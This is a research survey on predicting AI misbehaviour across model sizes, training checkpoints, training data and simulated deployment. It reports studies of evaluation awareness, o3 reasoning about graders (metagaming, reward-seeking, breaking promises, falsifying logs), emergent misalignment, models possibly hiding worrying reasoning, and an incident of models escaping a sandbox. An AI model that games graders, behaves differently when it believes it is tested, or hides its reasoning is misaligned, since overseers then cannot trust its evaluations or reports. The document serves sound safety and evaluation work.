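| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 51% |

An evaluator who tested only two of the six Qwen models could have chosen any of ten pairs, not counting those with the 1.5B model, whose probe score is almost the same as the 3B model's.

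| Smaller model | Larger models with a higher score | Larger models with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (0.711) | 3B, 14B, 32B | 7B |
| 3B (0.792) | none | 7B, 14B, 32B |
| 7B (0.690) | 14B, 32B | none |
| 14B (0.754) | none | 32B |

Awareness rises with size in five pairs of models and falls in five, so an evaluator who tested only two models could have found either trend, depending on which two. Including the 1.5B model gives 15 pairs, of which seven rise and eight fall. Testing three models would not have been much more reliable, since the three smallest show a steady rise while the 3B, 14B and 32B models show a steady fall.

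Sampling error explains only some of these differences. With 200 prompts of each kind, a score has a standard error of about 0.025, so the difference between 14B and 32B could easily be due to chance. The drop of 0.10 from 3B to 7B and Gemma 2's drop of 0.17 are too large to explain this way.

These results rule out a smooth law that holds in every family, but they don't rule out a modest average rise. A straight line fitted to the six Qwen scores has a slope of −0.008 per tenfold increase in size, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.08.

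Manek checked whether Qwen had memorised the prompts. Given the first 60% of a question, the Qwen models were no better than Gemma or Llama at reproducing the rest. These questions were also harder for all the models to predict than similar ones from the same benchmark. Qwen's training data may still have included a lot about AI testing, but the checks don't support leaving Qwen out.

### Size, instruction tuning and format

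Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models from seven families, most with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and a few with up to 32 billion. In their main test, they showed each model 500 chat transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

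Across all the models, awareness rose by about 0.07 with each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a base model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. At 0.07 per tenfold increase, that is equivalent to making the model 5 to 270 times as large. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen3 models made almost no difference. A developer that changed its post-training between two generations could therefore change awareness more than it would by scaling up the model.

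Much of the measured skill was sensitivity to format. Evaluation prompts often look like exam questions and real ones like casual messages, so Nayan and colleagues used a set of 5,733 prompts in which evaluation and real prompts each appear in both formats. On this set, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. Both models labelled almost anything that looked like a benchmark as a test. A Gemma 3 model with only 1 billion parameters scored highest on the controlled prompts, at 0.622.

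The cues that models respond to may also change with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small models to explain why they thought a prompt was a test. In models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting and artificial-looking details. At around 12 billion, about 60% did, and most of the rest involved remembering benchmarks or working out the purpose of the prompt. Stated reasons may not match what drove the answer, but the models also responded differently to attempts to suppress awareness. Rewriting the prompt changed the verdict of Gemma 3 1B in 46.5% of cases, while steering its internal activity did so in 17.5%. For the 12B model, the two methods were about equally effective, at 40.5% and 39.0%. Using the same correction for awareness at every size would therefore remove more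 of it from some models than from others.

### Whether the three studies disagree

| Study | What it measured | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Internal signal, including reversed layers | Stronger, with Qwen left out |
| Manek | Internal signal, excluding reversed layers | Mixed in Qwen 2.5, weaker in Gemma 2 |
| Nayan and colleagues | Judgements about chat transcripts | Slightly better on average |

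An AUROC can fall below 0.5 if test prompts consistently score lower than real ones. A layer at 0.2 separates the two kinds as well as a layer at 0.8, but in reverse. Chaudhary and colleagues measure distance from chance, so they count both as 0.3, but Manek reports only the highest AUROC, which ignores the layer at 0.2. Layers below 0.5 are probably common. In Nayan and colleagues' probe tests, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.48 across its layers, although its best layer reached 0.69. Manek's study, which gave Gemma 2 27B a low score, could therefore have missed a stronger reversed signal in that model.

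How well a model judges transcripts is different from whether it has a detectable internal signal. Nayan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two across their models (−0.11). In Manek's data, the Qwen model with the highest probe score was the least accurate when asked. One measure can therefore rise slightly while the other shows no trend.

Some of the disagreement remains even when the measures match. Nayan and colleagues also ran the probe on part of the same benchmark, and their scores for two Llama 3.2 models were within about 0.01 of Manek's. For Gemma 2, however, small differences in procedure reversed the trend between 2B and 9B. Manek found a fall from 0.756 to 0.660, while Nayan and colleagues found a rise from 0.687 to 0.707 in the instruction-tuned versions.

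Chaudhary and colleagues' Qwen results agree with Manek's, so the two studies differ mainly over whether to include Qwen. With Qwen included, neither study supports a law precise enough to forecast a larger model's awareness.

### From small open models to the frontier

None of the three studies tested a model above 70 billion parameters, and most of the models were below 15 billion. Many of these smaller models do little better than guessing, whereas the early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of a test in nearly every case. The two measures are not comparable, but the small models may rely on formatting cues that affect a frontier model much less. Frontier models also go through far more reinforcement learning, which may change awareness independently of size.

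Differences in training within a family can look like effects of size. Google trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 by distillation from a larger model, and trained the 27B version directly on text. Gemma 2's falling scores could reflect this difference in training as well as the increase in parameters. Developers may also tune small models for speed or for use on phones, and give their largest model the most safety training.

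A developer can avoid many of these problems because it controls how its models are trained. Before training its next large model, it could train several small ones with the planned data and methods, using more than one random seed at each size, and measure the propensities that concern it most. If the small models disagreed about the direction of a trend, the developer would know not to extrapolate it. Even if they agreed, the developer would have to assume that the trend holds for a model perhaps a hundred times larger, and the behaviours that require the most skill might not appear in the small models.

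## Testing checkpoints from a single training run

Developers can test a large model before its training is finished. They save checkpoints throughout training, and running the same scenarios on a series of them shows how a behaviour changes. Checkpoints from one run share their architecture, size and random starting values, so if a behaviour's rate is 2% before a stage and 8% after it, and sampling error is small, the training in between caused the rise. Testing at shorter intervals shows more precisely when the rise happened. If most of it came between steps 500 and 1,000 of an RL stage, the developer can look up which tasks the model was practising then.

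### Reasoning about tests in o3

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its RL on capability tasks, before it had any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples whose written reasoning explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this RL included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so o3 had not started calling every test an alignment test.

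The researchers also tracked a broader behavior they call *metagaming*, reasoning about how a task is scored or overseen instead of staying within its scenario. In one test, o3 had to answer a private survey and then give a safety board a copy, and its reasoning considered whether a hidden evaluation would compare the two. Metagaming rose during training on both alignment and capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because on a test that gives the model a reason to falsify logs, metagaming increased steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same.

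Misbehaviour did not necessarily rise with it. In the survey test, the rate of misaligned actions went up and down during RL but ended close to where it started.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya then compared the last of these RL checkpoints with the o3 that OpenAI released after further training, including safety training.

| Test | Metagaming, late RL | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late RL | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
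|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Between the late RL checkpoint and the finished model, misaligned actions became about six times as common on one test and almost vanished on another, so the checkpoint was a poor guide to how the finished model would behave.

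The rate in the log test may have fallen because later training made o3 more honest, or because o3 learned not to write such reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. Anyone who tested only the released model would have seen rates of 2.7% and 0.7% and would have had no reason to look for an explanation.

### What o3 does when it thinks a grader is watching

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour rather than written reasoning, because the reasoning can disappear while the motive behind it remains. They tested how far o3 acts on its beliefs about the *grader*, the automatic process that scores its answers, and called this *reward-seeking*. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders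 who want honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. A model that ignores graders should not favour whichever preference the documents give the grader.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needs that tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last column is calculated from the two rates.

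| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Each rate comes from about 300 samples, so sampling error is far too small to explain the change. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues have some evidence that later checkpoints were not just better at absorbing what the documents said. It comes from a larger experiment on four checkpoints, in which the documents disagreed about harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law. The documents' effect changed little during training when they set two of those other authorities against each other. The shift toward the grader was clear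 on short programming problems and on the promise test, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

Anthropic may have seen something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite its findings that Claude Fable 5's unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training, and that suppressing the internal signal for this reasoning changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

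### OLMo-3 stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the checkpoints of its OLMo-3 models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave checkpoints from every stage of training the same 444 harmful or adversarial requests, eight times each. An AI judge then flagged answers in which the model reasoned that the request might be a test.

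Such reasoning was negligible in pretraining, appearing in only about 1.2% of chains of reasoning at its last checkpoint. It became common during supervised fine-tuning. It fell sharply after *preference training*, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then rose again by about half during RL, on average across five benchmarks.

The RL result also explains why earlier research found that OLMo-3.1 mentioned tests nearly twice as often as OLMo-3. OLMo-3.1 had about three more weeks of RL but otherwise the same training data. Few pairs of releases differ in only one known way, so this kind of conclusion usually requires checkpoints.

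The training data probably explain the first rise. Bharadwaj and Kirk examined 6,735 safety-related prompts that appeared in both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. About 21% of the example answers in supervised fine-tuning mentioned a possible test, compared with 8% of the preferred answers in preference training and 1.6% of the rejected ones. The researchers suggest that preference training made the model mention tests less often because 8% is lower than 21%. A reader commenting on *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* objected that preference training pushes a model towards whatever is more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, so it should have made such mentions more frequent. It is therefore still unclear why preference training reduced them.

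The fall itself may depend on the test. Heidari and colleagues tested two sizes of OLMo-3 at each stage with questions from an honesty benchmark. The table gives the share of answers that showed any sign of evaluation awareness.

| Stage completed | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

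Both studies found that the models' stated awareness of being tested rose with supervised fine-tuning and, at 32 billion parameters, rose again in the final stage. But after preference training, Heidari and colleagues found a small increase in the 32B model, within sampling error, rather than a fall. The base models already had an internal signal that separated tests from ordinary use. This signal became clearer with supervised fine-tuning and then barely changed, even while the 32B model's stated awareness nearly doubled.

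Some weaknesses hardly change during training. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether OLMo-3 distinguishes sound sources from flawed ones, with about 7,680 trials per stage. The model's score for spotting incoherent methods went from 0.44 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.39 after preference training and 0.61 after two rounds of RL. Its score for spotting fabricated statistics went from 0.02 to 0.06. A developer who saw the first score improve might have assumed RL was making the model more sceptical in general.

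OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how different parts of training affect overseers' ability to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. Better pretraining and some architecture changes helped models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. RL and model-generated training data could make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

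### Stopping before misalignment appears

Checkpoints can also help a developer decide when to stop training. Models fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and saved a checkpoint every few steps during runs of about 40 steps. They also trained matching copies on secure code. They called a checkpoint safe if the model trained on insecure code was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code copy.

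Seven runs ended in emergent misalignment. For each, the table gives the last safe step and how much of the coding skill the model had learned by then.

| Model | Seed | Last safe step | Skill learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% |
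| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping at the last safe checkpoint would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Misalignment came after most of the learning, which for DeepSeek-V3.1 meant soon after step 8.

A developer can't assume that a stopping point that was safe in one run will be safe in another. In the two Qwen3-235B runs, step 24 was safe with one seed, but the last safe step with the other was 12. Three other models became significantly misaligned with only one of their two seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein found the safe steps by testing every checkpoint for misalignment, so early stopping works only for problems that a developer knows how to test for.

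A checkpoint can also pass the test despite a change that the test doesn't detect. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code counterpart, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version. Early stopping was less reliable for models trained on bad medical advice, avoiding the resulting untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

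### Checkpoints with no visible warning

In experiments on simulated users by Eshuijs and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model looked no different from the larger ones before RL. For the first half of its 300 training steps, it treated vulnerable users no worse than others, so a developer who stopped testing at step 150 would have reported a flat trend. Its exploitation of vulnerable users then rose sharply. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training held the behaviour back at first, and that its greater ability made the exploitation more effective once that protection failed.

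Standard safety tests given before RL did not help much either. Eshuijs and colleagues compared seven of them with the results in three settings. Three of the 21 correlations were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about one. The most useful test measured sycophancy. Models that did better on it exploited users less when a general-purpose chatbot gave the advice (rank correlation −0.87). Better scores on a discrimination test went with less exploitation in Therapy Talk but more in conversations about politics, and both correlations were significant.

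Measurements of a model's internal activity may give earlier warning, and they require fewer resources than a full set of behavioural tests. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on narrow datasets. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the model's internal activity had moved along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A statistical model trained on some datasets then predicted misalignment on others. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, defined as those with more than 6% misaligned answers, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

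The monitor may need recalibrating when the training method changes. In the main experiments, which updated only a small set of added parameters, the model's internal activity shifted gradually. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all the parameters, almost all of the shift had happened by step 10, so its size no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

### Fifty checkpoints are still one run

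Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor on 468 checkpoints from only 36 training runs, with 13 checkpoints each. The monitor missed about four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, or 1.8%. However, the model became dangerous in 24 of the runs, and the monitor raised the alarm late in four of those, or 17%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 37% if the runs were independent. For someone monitoring a single new run, the 17% is more relevant than the 1.8%.

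Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other because each one starts from the weights of the one before. If a behaviour's rate fluctuates around a steady level, and the correlation between one checkpoint and the next is 0.9, fifty checkpoints give an estimate of that level only about as precise as three independent ones would. If the rate drifts at random instead, a straight line fitted to the fifty checkpoints will usually show a trend that looks statistically significant, even though a repeat of the run could drift the other way.

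Even fifty independent measurements would say nothing about how another run of the same recipe would turn out. For an estimate of the recipe's typical rate, in log-odds, the standard error is

√(u²/R + v²/(R × K)),

where R is the number of runs, K is the number of effectively independent checkpoints from each, u is the standard deviation between runs, and v is the standard deviation between checkpoints of one run. Suppose u is 0.4 and v is 0.3.

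| Plan | Checkpoints tested | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One run, one checkpoint | 1 | 0.50 |
| One run, 50 checkpoints | 50 | 0.40 |
| Three runs, one checkpoint each | 3 | 0.29 |
| Three runs, five checkpoints each | 15 | 0.24 |

Three checkpoints from separate runs are worth more than 50 from one run, because extra checkpoints reduce only v.

The o3 results have this limitation. Højmark and colleagues calculate a probability of essentially 100% that the average effect of beliefs about the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints. That figure accounts for the limited number of answers they sampled, but not for how a second o3 run might have gone. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied the same run, so the two studies do not confirm each other independently. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also saw metagaming increase in more recent RL runs, which is more reassuring, though they give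 no figures for those runs.

Adding benchmarks does not solve the problem. Bharadwaj and Kirk noticed that OLMo-3's evaluation awareness tended to rise and fall at the same checkpoints on all five of their benchmarks, so a checkpoint that was unusually prone to mention tests tended to score high on all of them.

### Testing unfinished models and predicting the next one

An unfinished model may fail a test for reasons unrelated to its propensities. OLMo-3's earliest pretraining checkpoint never produced reasoning in the required format, and the last one did so in 68% of its answers. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore calculated awareness both as a share of all answers and as a share of correctly formatted ones. But counting every answer makes an incoherent model look unaware, and counting only correctly formatted answers compares a small, unusual subset of early answers with nearly all the later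 ones.

Schreiber and Goldstein avoided part of this problem by asking models to finish sentences, such as one about what they would do to someone who had betrayed them. Both base models and chat models can do this, but sentence completion has the same weakness as a questionnaire.

The meaning of a measurement can also shift during training. As o3's RL went on, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to whoever was overseeing or scoring the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot this. A search for a fixed list of words would have missed part of the rise in these references.

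A record of one training run, however complete, describes only one training recipe. If o3's explicit mentions of alignment tests had kept rising at the same rate in log-odds, the same amount of RL again would have taken them from 20.6% to 77%. That forecast applies to a longer version of the same run, but OpenAI's next model could start from different pretraining, be trained on different tasks and get its safety training at another point. Checkpoints are more useful for learning which stage causes a behaviour, because a developer that plans to triple or replace that stage then knows which behaviour to watch.

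### A schedule for testing

A developer could combine checkpoints with repeated runs and a fixed set of tests.

| When | What to test | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The previous release, using the final scenarios, prompts and grader | Whether a later difference comes from the test |
| End of pretraining | Sentence completions and internal measurements | What existed before post-training |
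| End of supervised fine-tuning and of preference training | The full set of tests | Which stage changed the behaviour |
| During RL | A cheap internal screen at every saved checkpoint, and the full set after each quarter of the stage | When the change began |
| Before release | The full set again, plus unused scenarios | Whether later training removed the behaviour or only its visible signs |
| Two repeats of post-training from the same base model | The full set at the end of each stage | How much of the change was chance |

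If safety training follows RL, this means about 15 full sets of tests, including one for the previous release. Repeating all of post-training may cost too much for the largest models. A developer could then repeat it on a smaller model from the same family, but would have to assume that the noise is similar. A change in the internal screen's reading should trigger extra tests, but the scheduled tests should go ahead even if the reading stays the same, because nobody has shown that such monitors work on frontier models during RL.

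As with a short series of releases, the developer should name in advance the behaviours that concern it most and how large a rise would make it pause. It should look especially closely at any behaviour that rises during RL and then falls steeply before release, and could apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to the checkpoints before and after the fall. If the later checkpoint still changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards, the improvement may not last when it believes nobody is grading.

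### Who can test checkpoints

Anyone with enough computing power can test checkpoints from OLMo-3's training run. Outsiders can also fill gaps in the published series. *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, by cbai-eval-awareness, repeats the first 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning and publishes five checkpoints from them. Bharadwaj and Kirk caution that OLMo's training differs considerably from that of frontier models, so results from OLMo may not apply to them.

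Access to frontier checkpoints depends on the developer. Højmark and colleagues could study o3's checkpoints because Apollo Research was working with OpenAI. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* includes results for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4, with Anthropic's permission. Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to GPT-4o's checkpoints, so they could not look for a safe stopping point. They tried a lower learning rate instead, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

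Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, and that outside assessments of whole training runs should become standard. Assessors would look at intermediate checkpoints, RL tasks, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. Independent evaluators would work inside the company, continuously if possible, with access similar to that of its senior alignment researchers, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They could test checkpoints themselves and read the developer's own results from throughout training, looking for propensities that rise and then suddenly drop.

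Training records would also help evaluators decide which measurements to trust. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error made part of the reward depend on the model's private reasoning in 8% of episodes in one RL process. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, so if worrying reasoning declined after such training, evaluators would have to consider that the model had learned to hide it.

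The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded assessments, but the pilots described in the proposal did not follow a model through training. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. That summer, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a sandbox and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR's later eleven-week assessment at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up research.

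Charnock and colleagues expect checkpoint tests to burden developers relatively little, because evaluators can run them alongside training without delaying a release. The main obstacle is secrecy about training methods and RL tasks. They suggest that in early pilots, evaluators could supply the tests and developers could run them on their own checkpoints. That would protect the developer's methods but reveal the test scenarios, so evaluators would need to hold back other scenarios for the finished model.

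## Forecasting from training data and simulated deployment

A developer can test checkpoints only after starting a training run, and can extend a trend only if it has several past releases made in much the same way. Three methods published in 2025 and 2026 have neither requirement, and each addresses a different weakness of comparing releases.

| Method | When a developer can use it | What it needs | Gap it fills |
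|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from training data | Before training | The planned data, and results from many earlier training runs | Past releases contain no information about a change of recipe |
| Extreme-value forecast | Once there is a model to test | The probability of misbehaviour for each test prompt | A trend can't use a measured rate of zero |
| Deployment simulation | Shortly before release | Recent conversations with an earlier model | Rates on artificial tests may not match rates in ordinary use |

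### Predicting misbehaviour from the data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, try to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure mode more common. Their benchmark has over 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Ten datasets each teach one failure mode in one field, such as flattery in business advice. Six contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two public collections of training examples, and most of these datasets have flawed examples mixed in.

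To determine which failures emerged, the researchers tested the models before and after fine-tuning, using 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode. They counted a failure only if the increase was statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning. Comparisons between releases rarely account for such drift.

The forecaster uses four numbers. The base rate α is how often the failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs, and b is how often the target model chose the misaligned answer before fine-tuning. The other two come from the data. One AI model searches the dataset and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns, and a second scores how coherently the data push a model towards the failure in question (γ). The dataset's highest such score for any failure is B. A logistic regression combines the four, each measured in standard deviations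 from its average:

log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b.

When all four variables are average, the forecast is 12%. It rises to 48% if B and γ are both one standard deviation higher, and to 71% if α is too. B and γ are so closely correlated that leaving γ out makes no difference to accuracy, so the negative weight on γ does not mean that targeted data are safer.

Chen and colleagues fitted the forecaster to results from the 12 weaker models and tested it on 426 questions about the five strongest, using datasets it had not seen. The failure emerged in 22% of these cases. The forecaster's AUROC was 0.801, where 0.5 is chance. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.134, compared with 0.173 for always answering 22%.

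### Training data or weaker models

Chen and colleagues also tested a favourable case of predicting a newer model's behaviour from that of older ones. They showed AI models how weaker models had behaved after fine-tuning on the same dataset, so the training recipe barely changed.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| AI model shown examples of the training data | 0.57–0.64 |
| The same, also shown weaker models' results | 0.72–0.76 |
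| Failure's base rate alone | 0.713 |
| Base rate and target model's prior tendency | 0.736 |
| AI model given all four numbers | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression with all four numbers | 0.801 |

Results from weaker models improved the forecasts, and most of the gain came from the first weaker model. Behaviour carries over from weak models to strong ones when the training is the same. Even so, these forecasts did little better than predicting the failure's base rate, and the regression beat them even though it didn't require training a model on the new data.

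The regression's lead over the best of them is only 0.04, and its score has a standard error of about 0.03. That standard error assumes the 426 questions are independent, although they share nine datasets. The regression also had the advantage of being trained on thousands of labelled examples, but that doesn't explain the whole lead, because an AI model given the four numbers in its prompt also scored 0.785. A forecaster that used both sources of evidence might do better still.

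Reading the training data helps a forecaster rank datasets by their risk of a given failure mode. Its AUROC on this task is about 0.8, while the base rate does no better than chance because it is the same for every dataset. For a fixed dataset, reading it doesn't improve on a forecast from the base rate and the model's prior tendency. Chen and colleagues call their system "mostly a dataset-level hazard estimator". In the training runs, differences between datasets accounted for 33% of the variation in outcomes and differences between models for 19%. Another 40%, which includes noise, came from particular combinations of model and dataset, and the forecaster has almost no information about those.

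The fine-tuning was also only a small-scale proxy for how developers train a new generation. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, which the models learned to imitate. Chen and colleagues did not test pretraining or RL. RL trains a model on its own attempts, so there may be no fixed set of answers to inspect beforehand.

Their use of the forecasts to clean training data shows a second weakness. Removing suspect examples from an ordinary chat dataset reduced misaligned multiple-choice answers in all four models. But when an AI auditor held long conversations with one of those models, GPT-4.1, the researchers could not distinguish the benefit from zero. The forecaster also covers only the 16 listed failures. A high B might warn of others, but the researchers leave that test to future work.

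*From Data to Behavior* (2026) also aims to predict unintended behaviour before training. Its method needs access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders could not use it on most commercial models.

### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

Two successive models can both score zero on a test and still differ in how often they would fail in heavy use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, but a test that sampled one answer would almost certainly record a zero.

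The riskiest prompts matter most, so the researchers borrow from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

If S(ψ) is the fraction of prompts that score above ψ, then for many distributions the highest scores fall close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in n should exceed is then

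Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and exp(−exp(−Q)) turns it back into a probability.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 0.01% for the 1-in-100 prompt and 0.1% for the 1-in-1,000 prompt. The scores are −2.22 and −1.93, which makes a equal to −8.0 and b equal to −22.4. For 100,000 prompts,

Q = −(11.5 − 22.4)/(−8.0) = −1.36,

so the worst prompt should have an elicitation probability of about 2%. If the model answered all 100,000 prompts once, the riskiest 1% of them would together give about a 40% chance of at least one failure. Yet if it had answered each of the 1,000 test prompts once, the developer would probably have seen none.

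Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

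Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* also tests propensities, with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. The prompts here were 100,000 different system prompts. The paper highlights an average error of 0.05 in the predicted probability, against 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, 0.14 against 0.18, in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, which are the questions where no system prompt in the small test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

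### When the tail is not a straight line

The formula assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the tested prompts, and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked the formula on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and predicted the worst of 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only about eight times as large.

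Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to three sources: chance, a tail that curves, and rare kinds of prompt that the small test lacks. Adding more prompts of the common kinds would not reveal the rare ones. Jones and colleagues generated their misuse prompts by giving one AI model the same instructions repeatedly, so their prompts were probably more uniform than real users' messages. That may be why their forecasts were more often too high.

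Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

Measuring elicitation probabilities can take a lot of compute when the behaviour has no fixed wording, because the evaluator has to sample many answers to each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

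The main benefit for comparing releases is finer measurement. If two models each misbehave in 0 of 1,000 runs, the rule of three gives both the same upper limit on their misbehavior rate, but their highest elicitation probabilities could differ a hundredfold. A forecaster would still need other evidence to predict the next model, because each line describes only one model.

### Replaying real conversations

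Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a representative sample of users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. AI graders check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. The share of replies that show each behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release, which the researchers later check by running the same graders on real conversations with the released model.

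The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour across four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release. After release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published predicted and actual rates have a correlation of 0.88, while using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87 and about the same median error.

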